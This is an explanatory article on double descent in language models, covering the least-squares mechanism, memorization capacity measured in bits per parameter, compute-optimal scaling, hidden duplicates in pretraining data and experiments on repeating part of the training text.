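# Double descent in language models: repeated training data, superposition and in-context learning

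## What double descent is and how language models are trained

In double descent, a machine-learning model's error on new data falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the model grows, training continues, or the amount of data increases. The peak occurs near the point where the model is just able to fit its training data exactly. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made the pattern widely known in 2018, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back at least to work by Manfred Opper decades earlier. The paper also shows the pattern in both linear models and neural networks.

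A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters to lower the training loss, the average prediction error on the training examples. The test loss is the average prediction error on examples not used in training. If the training loss keeps falling while the test loss rises, the model is overfitting, which means it is learning quirks of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. In one run from *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), a language model with 336 million parameters was trained on the same 7.4 million tokens (word fragments) of Korean web text 32 times. Its test loss reached a minimum of 4.89 after about five passes, then rose to 7.61 by the end.

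Statisticians have long explained such curves with the bias-variance trade-off. A model that is too simple misses real structure (bias), and one that is too flexible changes a great deal with its particular training sample (variance). On this account, a model big enough to drive its training loss to zero should generalize badly, and a bigger one should do worse still. But large neural networks, which can fit even random labels, often perform better than smaller ones on new data. Double descent reconciles this observation with the classical account, which holds up to the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model becomes just able to fit its training data exactly. Past that point, making the model larger improves its performance on new data again.

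### Why the error peaks: the case of least squares

The mechanism is easiest to see in ordinary linear regression. In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, Nakkiran (2019) fitted a linear model to $n$ data points, each with $d$ random input features and a target equal to a linear function of those features plus noise. Gradient descent fits the model's $d$ coefficients, all starting at zero.

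With many more points than coefficients, no setting of the coefficients matches every target. Least squares minimizes the total squared error, and the noise mostly averages out. When $n = d$, exactly one setting matches every target, including the noise, and its coefficients have to be very large. With fewer points than coefficients, infinitely many settings fit perfectly, and gradient descent ends at the one with the smallest norm (the smallest sum of squared coefficients). That solution also fits the noise, but because its coefficients are small, the noise causes much less error on other inputs.

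*Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the coefficients must be so large at $n = d$. Each data point is a vector in $d$-dimensional space. The first $d-1$ vectors leave one direction uncovered, so the regression can learn about that direction only from the last vector. A random vector usually lies mostly along the directions already covered, with only a small component in the new one. If the data vary by only 0.01 along that direction and the noise in the target is 0.1, the fitted slope is off by about 10, and so is the prediction for a test point one unit out along the same direction.

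In symbols, each direction $v$ in the training data contributes

$$\frac{1}{s}\,(x_{\text{test}}\cdot v)\,(u\cdot e)$$

to the prediction error. Here $s$ is the singular value, a measure of how much the training inputs vary along $v$. The factor $x_{\text{test}}\cdot v$ measures how far the test point extends that way, and $u\cdot e$ is the part of the training targets, along the matching direction $u$, that even the best linear model could not explain. The smallest nonzero $s$ tends to be at its lowest when $n = d$, and the error blows up there.

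Nakkiran also gives approximate formulas, accurate for large $d$. Write $\beta$ for the true coefficients and $\sigma$ for the size of the noise. The expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)\|\beta\|^2+\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n}\quad (n<d), \qquad\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d}\quad (n>d).$$

For $d = 1000$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\|\beta\| = 1$, they work out as follows.

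| Data points | Excess test error |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | diverges |
| 1,010 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

Increasing the number of data points from 900 to 990 makes the predictions about five times worse. The error rises because the noise term grows by more than the first term of the left-hand formula shrinks. The first term shrinks steadily because more data give more information about the true coefficients.

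The table varies the amount of data, but varying the number of parameters works equally well because double descent depends on the ratio of data to parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve $y = 2x + \cos(25x)$ with 1 to 200 polynomial terms. Near the threshold, the fitted curve swung wildly between the data points. With far more terms, it still passed through every point but swung much less.

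The same analysis implies that removing any one of the three factors in the product above should remove the peak. Schaeffer and colleagues found this in ordinary regressions on three real datasets (life expectancy, California house prices and diabetes), all of which had a sharp peak when the three factors were present. Ridge regularization, the linear counterpart of weight decay, limits the effect of small singular values. The peak also does not appear when test points stay within directions that the training data covers well, or when the model class can match the targets perfectly. Targets with no random noise can still produce a peak if they contain a deterministic pattern that the model class cannot express.

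### Size, time and data

A neural network has no single number equivalent to $d$. Parameter count is the usual substitute, but *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cautions that it may be a poor measure of complexity in nonlinear models. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring effective model complexity, which is the largest number of training examples on which a given training procedure reaches, on average, close to zero training error. It depends on the architecture, the data and the length of training. They hypothesized that a change that raises this number lowers test error when the number is well below or well above the actual count of training examples, and may raise test error when the two are close. They call the hypothesis informal. They did not specify how wide the range is in which test error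 may rise, and they chose 0.1 as a heuristic cut-off for "close to zero" training error.

If that is right, there are several ways to run into the peak:

- **Model size.** The dataset and the (large) number of training steps stay fixed while the model grows. Nakkiran and colleagues widened an image classifier, ResNet18, and trained each version for 4,000 passes on the CIFAR-10 image collection with 15% of the labels scrambled. Test error peaked around the width at which the network could just fit the data.
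- **Training time.** The model and the dataset stay fixed while passes over the data accumulate, which is epoch-wise double descent. Only sufficiently large models show it. A medium-sized one that barely reaches zero training error by the end gives an ordinary U, and one too small to get there just keeps improving.
- **Amount of data.** The model and the training procedure stay fixed while examples are added. Extra examples lower the whole error curve, but they also take a bigger model to fit, so the peak moves towards larger sizes. A model that was safely past the peak can end up on top of it.

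Wrong labels make double descent much more visible. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the curve of test error against model size had a plateau, which grew into a peak as label noise increased. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, there was a peak even with clean labels.

### The early evidence from transformers

The same 2019 work contains the first evidence that bears on language. The researchers trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but in their original encoder-decoder form and on translation. The main dataset was IWSLT'14, German-to-English translations of TED talks with about 160,000 sentences, which they also cut down to 18,000 and to 4,000. They also used a 200,000-sentence sample of the English-French WMT'14 set. They varied the width of a six-layer model and trained each version for 80,000 gradient steps without dropout (the random switching-off of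 units that usually limits overfitting). Models trained on the 4,000-sentence set saw each sentence more than 20 times, since 80,000 steps would cover the set 20 times at one sentence per step and real batches hold many sentences.

Test loss on these datasets showed double descent as model size increased, without artificial label noise. The result that drew the most attention was a comparison of the two small subsets. Going from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences generally lowered the loss curve but moved its peak toward larger models, and for a band of intermediate sizes, the model trained on more data had higher test loss.

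More training sentences always helped when Nakkiran and colleagues used early stopping, which means keeping the model from the point in training when its test loss was lowest. They also list the transformer runs as showing double descent in model size but not over epochs. Their epoch-wise curves come from image classifiers with noisy labels, so the 2019 results give no example of a transformer whose test loss recovered just because training went on longer.

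Later papers have reproduced the model-size result. Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, found double descent on both IWSLT'14 and 200,000 randomly chosen WMT'14 sentences, again training for 80,000 steps without dropout or weight decay. *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) reports it on a related German-English dataset from 2016, where early stopping again cut the test loss significantly. All of these experiments made many passes over small datasets, with most of the usual protections against overfitting turned off. Whether large language models meet similar conditions depends on how they are trained.

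### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its 96 gigabytes of web text contained 22.9 billion tokens, with roughly 1.4 tokens per word and 4.2 bytes per token. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. The loss is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

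If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/8, the loss is 2.08 nats, or 3 bits. At 4.2 bytes per token, that is about 0.7 bits per byte, a unit that can be used to compare models with different vocabularies. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss in nats, or 8 in this example.

This number is still the main measure of pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should use it to compare their models. Small differences matter. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of held-out code fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure describes the raw pretrained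 model and does not depend on later reinforcement learning.

An epoch is one pass over a dataset. The compute needed for training depends on the number of parameters, $N$, and the number of tokens processed, $D$, counting every repeat. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or $2N$ operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, $4N$, so training takes about $6ND$ operations in total. Kaplan and colleagues leave the parameters of the vocabulary table out of $N$. They also omit the computation that grows with input length, which is small in most of their models.

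For a fixed budget, a bigger model therefore means fewer tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split by training over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final loss with

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $E$ stands for the unpredictability of text itself and the other two terms for the penalties of a limited model and limited training. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come out close to each other, and when they are equal, the best ratio of $D$ to $N$ is the same at every budget; *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the derivation. The ratio is about 20. A model with 1 billion parameters should get 20.2 billion tokens by their estimate, and one with 10 billion should get 205 billion. They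 tested the prediction with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size with the same compute budget, on nearly every task.

Twenty tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb for minimizing loss on a given training budget. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the stable quantity is bytes per parameter, so the figure in tokens changes with the vocabulary. The rule also leaves out the cost of running the model. A company that expects heavy use will train a smaller model for longer, because that model is cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected the figures for 257 models in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*. Among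 standard (dense) models, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for those with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion.

Some of those tokens are repeated text. Huang and colleagues describe training for several epochs on the best sources as common practice, and *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that the developers of the Phi-4 model reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data. It matters whether the whole corpus repeats or only part of it, a distinction that *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) also draws. Three more symbols are needed to describe both cases. $U$ is the number of unique tokens. The repeat count $R$ is the number of times training goes over a repeated document, or over the whole corpus when all of it repeats. The repeated fraction $f$ is the share of all training tokens that comes from repeated documents.

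If every document repeats, $f = 1$ and $D = RU$. If only some do, the distinct text in those documents, called the repeated pool, has $fD/R$ tokens. For example, a model with 5 billion parameters might train on 100 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. If a tenth of those tokens come from documents that appear 100 times each, the repeated pool is 100 million tokens and $U$ is 90.1 billion.

This model's training data has about 18 unique tokens per parameter, so by a crude count its training as a whole is far from the peak. The repeated pool, however, has only one token for every 50 parameters. These ratios can't settle how close either is to the peak, because a token is not equivalent to one equation in a regression, and we can't determine from the parameter count how much text a network can fit exactly in its training time. That leaves the question of which parts of present-day training come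 near an interpolation threshold.

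## Ordinary pretraining: one pass over mostly new text

Pretraining proceeds in steps, each of which adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on one batch of text. In single-epoch pretraining, each document should appear only once, so nothing in a batch has influenced the parameters by the time it arrives. The loss just before the update is therefore an estimate of the test loss. Write $\theta_t$ for the parameters at step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch and $\ell$ for the loss. Averaged over the batches that might have come up,

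$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_t; B_t)\big] = L_{\text{test}}(\theta_t),$$

as long as the batches and the test text come from the same mix of sources. A single batch gives a noisy estimate, but it has no bias toward a low number. The same is true of the gradient, so on average each step pushes the test loss itself down.

Epoch-wise double descent requires a period when the test loss rises while the training loss keeps falling. In a single pass, the two losses measure the same quantity apart from noise. If the test loss rises, perhaps because the learning rate is too high, the training loss rises too, and the cause is not overfitting. Each update does leave the model slightly better on the batch it used than on similar text, but the model never trains on that batch again, so it can't go on to fit it exactly. The Korean-language model in the previous section was in this position during the first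 of its 32 passes, and its test loss began to rise only after about five.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues' 2019 hypothesis depends on how many examples a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. One pass over text leaves a loss of a few bits per token, which is far from a perfect fit, so that number is practically zero for small and large models alike. Every model is then well below the threshold, and a larger one should simply do better. This leaves open whether a large model could fit its training text exactly with enough passes.

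### Measuring capacity in bits

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the threshold from linear regression to neural networks as $N \approx D$, or one token per parameter. This rule is convenient, but tokens differ in how much there is to memorize. The second half of a common phrase contains almost no new information, while each digit of an unfamiliar phone number contains about 3.3 bits.

The threshold can be somewhere else even in models simple enough to solve on paper. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) analyses one in which the peak lies where $N$ is proportional to $D^{1/(\alpha_1+1)}$, with $\alpha_1$ describing how sparse the features in the data are. If $\alpha_1 = 1$, a hundred times more data moves the peak to models only ten times larger.

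A better comparison puts both sides in bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how many bits about its particular training examples a transformer can hold. Their definition comes from data compression. A model that gives a text probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the better it predicts the text, the shorter the code. Some of that saving comes from general knowledge of the language, which they remove by comparing the trained model with a reference model that stands for the general patterns:

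$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{trained}}(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it. If the reference model needs fewer bits than the trained model, memorization is counted as zero.

To measure how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues first used data with no general patterns. Each example was a string of 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704, and a model can't compress a string it hasn't trained on. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture, from about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, for a million steps on datasets of many sizes. The models memorized small datasets completely. On larger ones, the total number of memorized bits reached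 a limit that adding more strings didn't raise. Morris and colleagues took each model's highest total across datasets as its memorization capacity.

Capacity grew almost in proportion to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model in their table, with 6.86 million parameters, held 25.1 million bits when trained with 16-bit numbers, enough for about 36,000 random strings. The models averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the bits used to store each parameter increased capacity by only 9%. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter.

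These figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data. They also depend on the task. Morris and colleagues mention an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of around 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same general method with random labels on another family of small transformers and found only 0.78 bits per parameter from 96 training runs. I would therefore treat 3.6 bits per parameter as a generous approximation.

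Reaching that point also took many passes over the data. Training ran for a million steps of 2,048 strings each, or about 256 passes over the largest dataset, which had 8 million strings. In the training run that Morris and colleagues examined for convergence, the model had stored about 2 million bits of that dataset by the end, compared with roughly 3.6 million on smaller datasets. They expected it to store more with further epochs. A single pass would presumably leave far more of the capacity unused.

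### Where double descent begins

The same experiments also show double descent. On random strings, the best possible test loss is 11 bits per token, which a model gets by treating all 2,048 tokens as equally likely. A model that has memorized its training strings also makes confident predictions on new ones, which raises its test loss. Morris and colleagues found that test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it.

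They repeated the experiment on FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, this time estimating the information in the dataset from how well a reference model compressed it. The turn again came when the dataset's size in bits passed the model's capacity, which took roughly 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens, depending on the model. If each token carried 4 bits, for example, 100,000 sequences would contain 25.6 million bits, about as much as a model with 7 million parameters can hold.

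This is double descent in the amount of data. Morris and colleagues suggest that once a model can't store every example separately, it has to share information between examples, and this shared information carries over to new text. Their measurements fit that explanation, since as the text dataset grew, memorization rose, levelled off near capacity, and then fell while performance on new text improved. But they offer the explanation as a theory, and the experiments don't isolate sharing as the cause. They also warn that their results may not hold for other datasets, architectures or training setups.

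The location of the turn is useful for ordinary pretraining because it lets us ask how far a real training run is from the threshold, even if that run makes only one pass over its data.

### A worked comparison

To fit its training text exactly, a model has to store the information in the text that general patterns don't predict. The loss of a well-trained model is a reasonable measure of how much information that is. If the loss is 3 bits per token, a compute-optimal run with 20 tokens per parameter would require each parameter to store 60 bits. A model's capacity is about 3.6 bits per parameter, so even with unlimited passes it could store only about 6% of what it would need.

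The break-even point is 3.6 bits per parameter divided by 3 bits per token, or 1.2 tokens per parameter. This is close to the $N \approx D$ rule only because the two bit values happen to be similar.

Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3 bits per token, its training text contains about 5.6 terabytes of information, and memorizing all of it would require storing 5,625 bits in each parameter. The model can memorize around 3.6 gigabytes. The table adds the medians for dense models from the previous section.

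| Training run | Tokens per parameter | Bits per parameter | Multiple of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Compute-optimal | 20 | 60 | 17 |
| Median, 10–100 billion parameters | 210 | 630 | 175 |
| Median, 1–10 billion parameters | 1,040 | 3,120 | 870 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 5,625 | 1,560 |

The token counts in the lower rows may include some repeats, which would make the true multiples slightly lower. The same pattern holds for larger recent runs. The Llama 4 models were trained on up to 40 trillion tokens, and a model would need about 33 trillion parameters to memorize that much text at 3 bits per token.

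The 3 bits are an assumption, and better models leave fewer bits to memorize. Code is especially predictable. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.76 on its held-out code for a recent model, compared with 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the plotted quantity as the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities, so the unit is nats per token, and 0.76 nats is about 1.1 bits. At that rate, 20 tokens per parameter still gives 22 bits per parameter, six times the capacity. The lower capacity estimates would widen the gap again.

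Membership-inference attacks also give a more direct sign that models trained on large datasets retain little of the average example. Such an attack tries to tell from a model's loss whether a given text was in its training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for the success of these attacks, then tested it on larger models. On a GPT-2 model with 1.56 billion parameters, the attack scored 0.96 when the model was trained on 18.9 million examples and 0.55 when it was trained on 171 million, where 0.5 is chance. The formula predicts that attacks will score at chance on models trained with 100 or more tokens per parameter.

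A model may be far too small to memorize its whole dataset and still fit parts of it closely, which averages can hide. One of the small models, with 20 million parameters, had trained on more English web text than it could memorize, yet it memorized some sequences very well. Nearly all of the twenty it memorized best contained text in other languages. It could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from its first token.

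### Scaling laws without a bump

Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent generally does not appear in the language-model scaling studies by Kaplan and colleagues and by Hoffmann and colleagues, or in similar work on vision transformers. The language-model studies cover hundreds of models between them, so they should have shown a peak if size alone could cause one. Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest that the reason is regularization, some of it explicit and some from early stopping and the randomness of gradient descent on small batches.

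They class double descent as an edge case, a phenomenon that challenges intuition but doesn't appear prominently in practical applications. In their view, an explanation that applies only to double descent may be worth no more than the solution to a puzzle. They do think it is useful for testing general theories of learning, and they credit it with prompting researchers to re-examine overfitting and the role of memorization.

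The missing bump doesn't rule out double descent. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, loss falls steadily as $N$ and $D$ increase, so the formula can't produce a peak. A peak could appear only as a group of runs that the formula fits badly, and only if the experimenters had trained models near the peak. *Practical Scaling Laws* reports no double descent in its experiments and gives two likely reasons. It records the best validation loss so far in each run, which suppresses the peak, and its model sizes are widely spaced, so a narrow peak could fall between them.

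The regression example from the previous section shows how easily this can happen. With 1,000 coefficients, the excess error is 0.32 at 700 data points and 0.025 at 1,400. Someone who tried only those two sizes would see the error fall and miss the spike at 1,000. The solvable model in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* likewise follows smooth power laws on either side of a sharp peak. The paper attributes that peak to fitting the data without ridge regularization, not to scaling laws as such.

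For runs that make one pass over fresh text, though, none of these explanations is really needed, because each batch is new and, at 20 tokens per parameter, the dataset is about 17 times larger than the model could memorize. Jeffares and van der Schaar's practical conclusion therefore seems right for this kind of training, even if regularization isn't the main reason. The same evidence is much weaker for training that repeats data, because most scaling experiments weren't run under conditions where a peak would be likely.

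OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which Pachocki published in November 2026, covers 13 base models. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and similar scores for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. On this reading, the loss across successive releases fell until GPT-4.5, rose, and then fell again.

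The bump has the shape of a double descent, but it may simply reflect model size. As thezvi notes, GPT-4.5 was a larger model, and a company that releases one big model between smaller ones will get a bump on a graph plotted by date. Testing for double descent requires knowing each model's size, its number of unique tokens and how often they were repeated. Raschka wishes for a version with training compute on the horizontal axis, but that would still leave out the repeats.

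There are also smaller doubts about the record, because the vocabulary changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects loss per token, and because OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. The curve Kaplan published in December for Anthropic's models also plots loss by date. It shows loss falling, but it can't settle the question either.

### Duplicates in a nominal single pass

The main objection is that a single pass may still repeat some text, because the dataset can contain copies of the same document. When the model reaches a second copy, the first has already influenced its parameters, so the loss on the second copy is too low to be a fair estimate of the test loss. The argument from fresh batches therefore fails for that part of the data.

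Developers remove duplicates before training, but the usual methods miss some. FineWeb consists of many snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its creators removed duplicates from each snapshot separately, so a page that stayed online could enter the collection several times. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes the remaining duplication as substantial, and its developers ran two more rounds of filtering on the text they took from FineWeb. Cutting documents into short pieces creates more duplicates. When Morris and colleagues truncated FineWeb texts to 64 tokens, 1% to 2% of the sequences became duplicates, which they removed.

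Exact copies can be found, but a translation or close paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original, and whether it acts as a duplicate could depend on the model. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* by comparing gradients, the directions in which training on different documents would change a model's parameters. They took 1,000 documents from an already deduplicated educational subset of FineWeb, translated each into Chinese, French and German, and made altered English versions by swapping characters, deleting words or capitalizing every other letter.

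For each document, they then measured the similarity between its gradient and that of its altered version, using pairs of unrelated English documents as the baseline. In weaker models, the gradients of several kinds of altered version, such as French translations, were no more similar to the original's than those of unrelated English documents were, so language or capitalization affected the gradient more than meaning did. In more capable models, the gradients of the altered versions were consistently more similar to the original's. This effect also strengthened during training, and larger models reached a given level of it in fewer steps.

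Larger models also train on more text, in which such pairs are more common. Kazdan and colleagues used another model to turn about 190 million documents into vectors that represent their meaning, then looked for each document's nearest neighbour within samples of 10,000 to 100 million. Nearest neighbours get closer as any sample grows, but the distance shrank much faster in samples above 10 million documents than in those below about a million, where it followed a predictable power law. In a collection of 44 million synthetic documents, the distance departed from the power law at a sample size about ten times smaller.

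They summarize the combined effect with an effective sample size. Suppose training uses $n$ documents that express $K$ distinct meanings, and let $\rho$ be the similarity of the gradients of two documents with the same meaning, from 0 to 1. The training signal is then worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

independent documents. With 100 million documents and 10 million meanings, a model with $\rho = 0.1$ gets the equivalent of 50 million documents. One with $\rho = 0.5$ gets fewer than 17 million from the same text. (These values of $\rho$ are illustrations, not measurements.)

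The increase in test loss is harder to determine. Kazdan and colleagues didn't have the resources to train models large enough to recognize paraphrases, so they used exact repeats as a worst-case substitute. They built pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents, sampled from each pool with replacement, and trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on the samples at the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. They compared the results with runs that had almost no repeats.

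Even a small pool did little harm to the smaller models, but the penalty grew quickly for the larger ones, so extrapolating from the small runs would have underestimated the larger models' loss. A formula in which the proportional penalty is $a\,C^{\beta}K^{-\gamma}$, where $C$ is compute and $K$ is the pool size, predicted the losses with an average error of 0.77%. Nobody knows $K$ for real text, but estimating it from the distances between neighbouring documents raised the error only to 0.90%.

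Part of that pattern comes from the design. A compute-optimal model with ten times the parameters also trains on ten times the tokens, so it trains on each document in the same pool about ten times as often. But a simpler formula based only on the ratio of draws to pool size substantially underestimated the loss of the largest run on the smallest pool, so something about scale made the repeats more harmful. Kazdan and colleagues take this as support for their account of meaning, which seems a stretch. At any given moment in training, an exact copy produces the same gradient as the original in a model of any size, so a better grasp of meaning can't explain the difference. A simpler possible explanation is that larger models memorize faster.

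These experiments show that hidden repetition can make a nominal single pass less effective than it appears, but they don't show double descent. In the fitted formula, the penalty only grows as the pool shrinks and never peaks and then falls. However, the pool sizes were far enough apart that the experiments could have missed a narrow peak.

Duplicates could not easily bring a whole corpus near the threshold either. They would have to cut the distinct information by a factor of 17 in a compute-optimal run, and by about 1,560 for Llama 3 8B. But duplicates aren't spread evenly, and a small set of heavily repeated documents can fit well within a model's capacity. In the previous section's example, the repeated pool of 100 million tokens contains about 300 million bits, less than 2% of what the 5-billion-parameter model could store.

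## Repeating a small part of the training text: the 2022 experiments

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models at the AI company Anthropic on a mixture of fresh text and a pool of about 100 million tokens repeated about 100 times. One model with 800 million parameters had a test loss nearly as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model, even though 90% of its training tokens were fresh.

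The 2022 experiments were the first controlled study of what happens when only part of the training text repeats. Earlier researchers had found that removing duplicates improves language models. But duplicates on the web differ in number, length and quality at the same time, so removing them doesn't show which kinds of repetition harm the model.

### The design

Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, whatever its size. A fraction $f$ of those tokens came from a repeated pool, sampled at random from the same text, and the rest appeared only once. With $f$ fixed, more repeats meant a smaller pool. At $f = 10\%$, a model could train on 1 billion tokens 10 times, 100 million tokens 100 times, or 10 million tokens 1,000 times. In each case it would also train on 90 billion fresh tokens and use the same compute, so any difference in test loss must come from the makeup of the other 10 billion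 tokens.

Hernandez and colleagues varied the number of parameters by about three orders of magnitude, the size of the pool by two and a half, and the repeated fraction by two. Their main results cover fractions from 3% to 90%, because the runs at 1% were too noisy to use in the fits.

The text came from a collection of 400 billion tokens, more than half of it filtered web pages and about a third books, so a run of 100 billion tokens could not use it all. The test text contained none of the repeated data. The team took its training settings from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). Askell, Bai and colleagues had also removed near-copies from their data. If the team did the same, few unplanned repeats would have been left.

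In all the standard models, the width was 128 times the number of layers. This gives $N \approx 197{,}000 \times \text{layers}^3$ parameters, not counting the vocabulary table, so the 800-million-parameter model had 16 layers and the 340-million-parameter model had 12.

To measure the damage from repetition, Hernandez and colleagues trained control models on unique text and fitted a power law to their test loss as a function of size. They used this fit to find a model's effective model size, which is the size of a control model that would reach the same loss. If a model with 800 million parameters trained on repeated text does only as well as a control with 400 million, repetition has halved its effective size.

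This measure makes small differences in loss look large. The team roughly estimates a loss of 2.0 nats per token for a model with 800 million parameters and 2.2 for one with 400 million, so halving the effective size raises the loss by only 10%. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* replaces the measure with one based on wasted compute, which is closer to how developers plan their training runs.

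### The worst repeat count is in the middle

At $f = 10\%$, the 800-million-parameter model did worst at roughly 100 repeats. Repeating a larger pool a few times did far less harm, and so did repeating a tiny pool thousands of times. The worst repeat count also depended on the size of the model:

- **At 1,220 repeats**, models with 10 to 100 million parameters performed like controls about 0.55 times their size. With 1 billion parameters, the figure was back up to 0.8.
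- **At 122 repeats**, models followed the ordinary scaling law almost exactly up to about 100 million parameters. Larger ones fell behind, and the dip was centred on about 1 billion.

Small trial runs can therefore be misleading. A developer who tested 122 repeats on models of up to 100 million parameters would have found almost no harm and had no warning of the harm at 800 million.

At 122 repeats, the test loss departed from the scaling law at about the model size where the training loss on the pool approached zero. This looks like an interpolation threshold for the pool alone. The 800-million-parameter model trained on 125 tokens per parameter, about 100 times more text than it could have memorized by the estimate in the previous section, so it could not have fit the whole corpus. Hernandez and colleagues suggest treating a training loss close to zero on the repeated text as a warning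 sign that the repeats are probably doing harm.

Larger models still did better in absolute terms. At about 120 repeats, the 800-million-parameter model performed like a control with nearly 340 million parameters, which is better than a 100-million-parameter model that repetition had hardly affected. So at $f = 10\%$ the scaling curve bends away from its usual line, but test loss doesn't necessarily rise with model size.

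The damage increased steeply with the repeated fraction. At 3%, even the worst repeat count reduced effective size by a factor of at most 1.15. At 50%, the effective size of the 800-million-parameter model fell by a factor of 10, and a model with 1.5 million parameters performed like one with 30,000. At 90%, the reduction reached a factor of 73.

Some of the damage at high fractions comes from a shortage of fresh text. At $f = 90\%$, only 10 billion tokens come from outside the pool, while the control model trained on 100 billion unique tokens. The effective size reflects the combined harm from this shortage and from the repeats. At $f = 10\%$, the shortage matters much less. Hernandez and colleagues point out that leaving out the repeated tenth would have harmed the model much less than training on it did.

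Later experiments support the basic finding. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* also reports a peak at intermediate repeat counts, under compute-optimal budgets. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that concentrating repeats on fewer samples raises the loss even when the model size and the total and unique token counts stay the same.

### A peak across runs and a peak within one run

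The peak at $f = 10\%$ appears in a comparison of finished models, where each point on the curve is the final loss of a separate run with its own repeat count. Such a curve can have a peak even if the test loss fell throughout every run, as long as it fell less in some runs than in others.

Strictly speaking, this repetition peak isn't double descent. The repeat count isn't model size, training time or amount of data, and the pool of repeated text shrinks as the count goes up. The curve also lacks the initial fall. It starts at the loss of a run without repeats, rises, and then falls most of the way back.

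Hernandez and colleagues also tracked the test loss of 800-million-parameter models throughout training with a much more extreme mixture. When 90% of the tokens came from the pool and the repeat count was between about 100 and 10,000, the loss of several models fell, rose and fell again over the course of a single run. These runs show epoch-wise recovery in a transformer, which the 2019 translation experiments did not.

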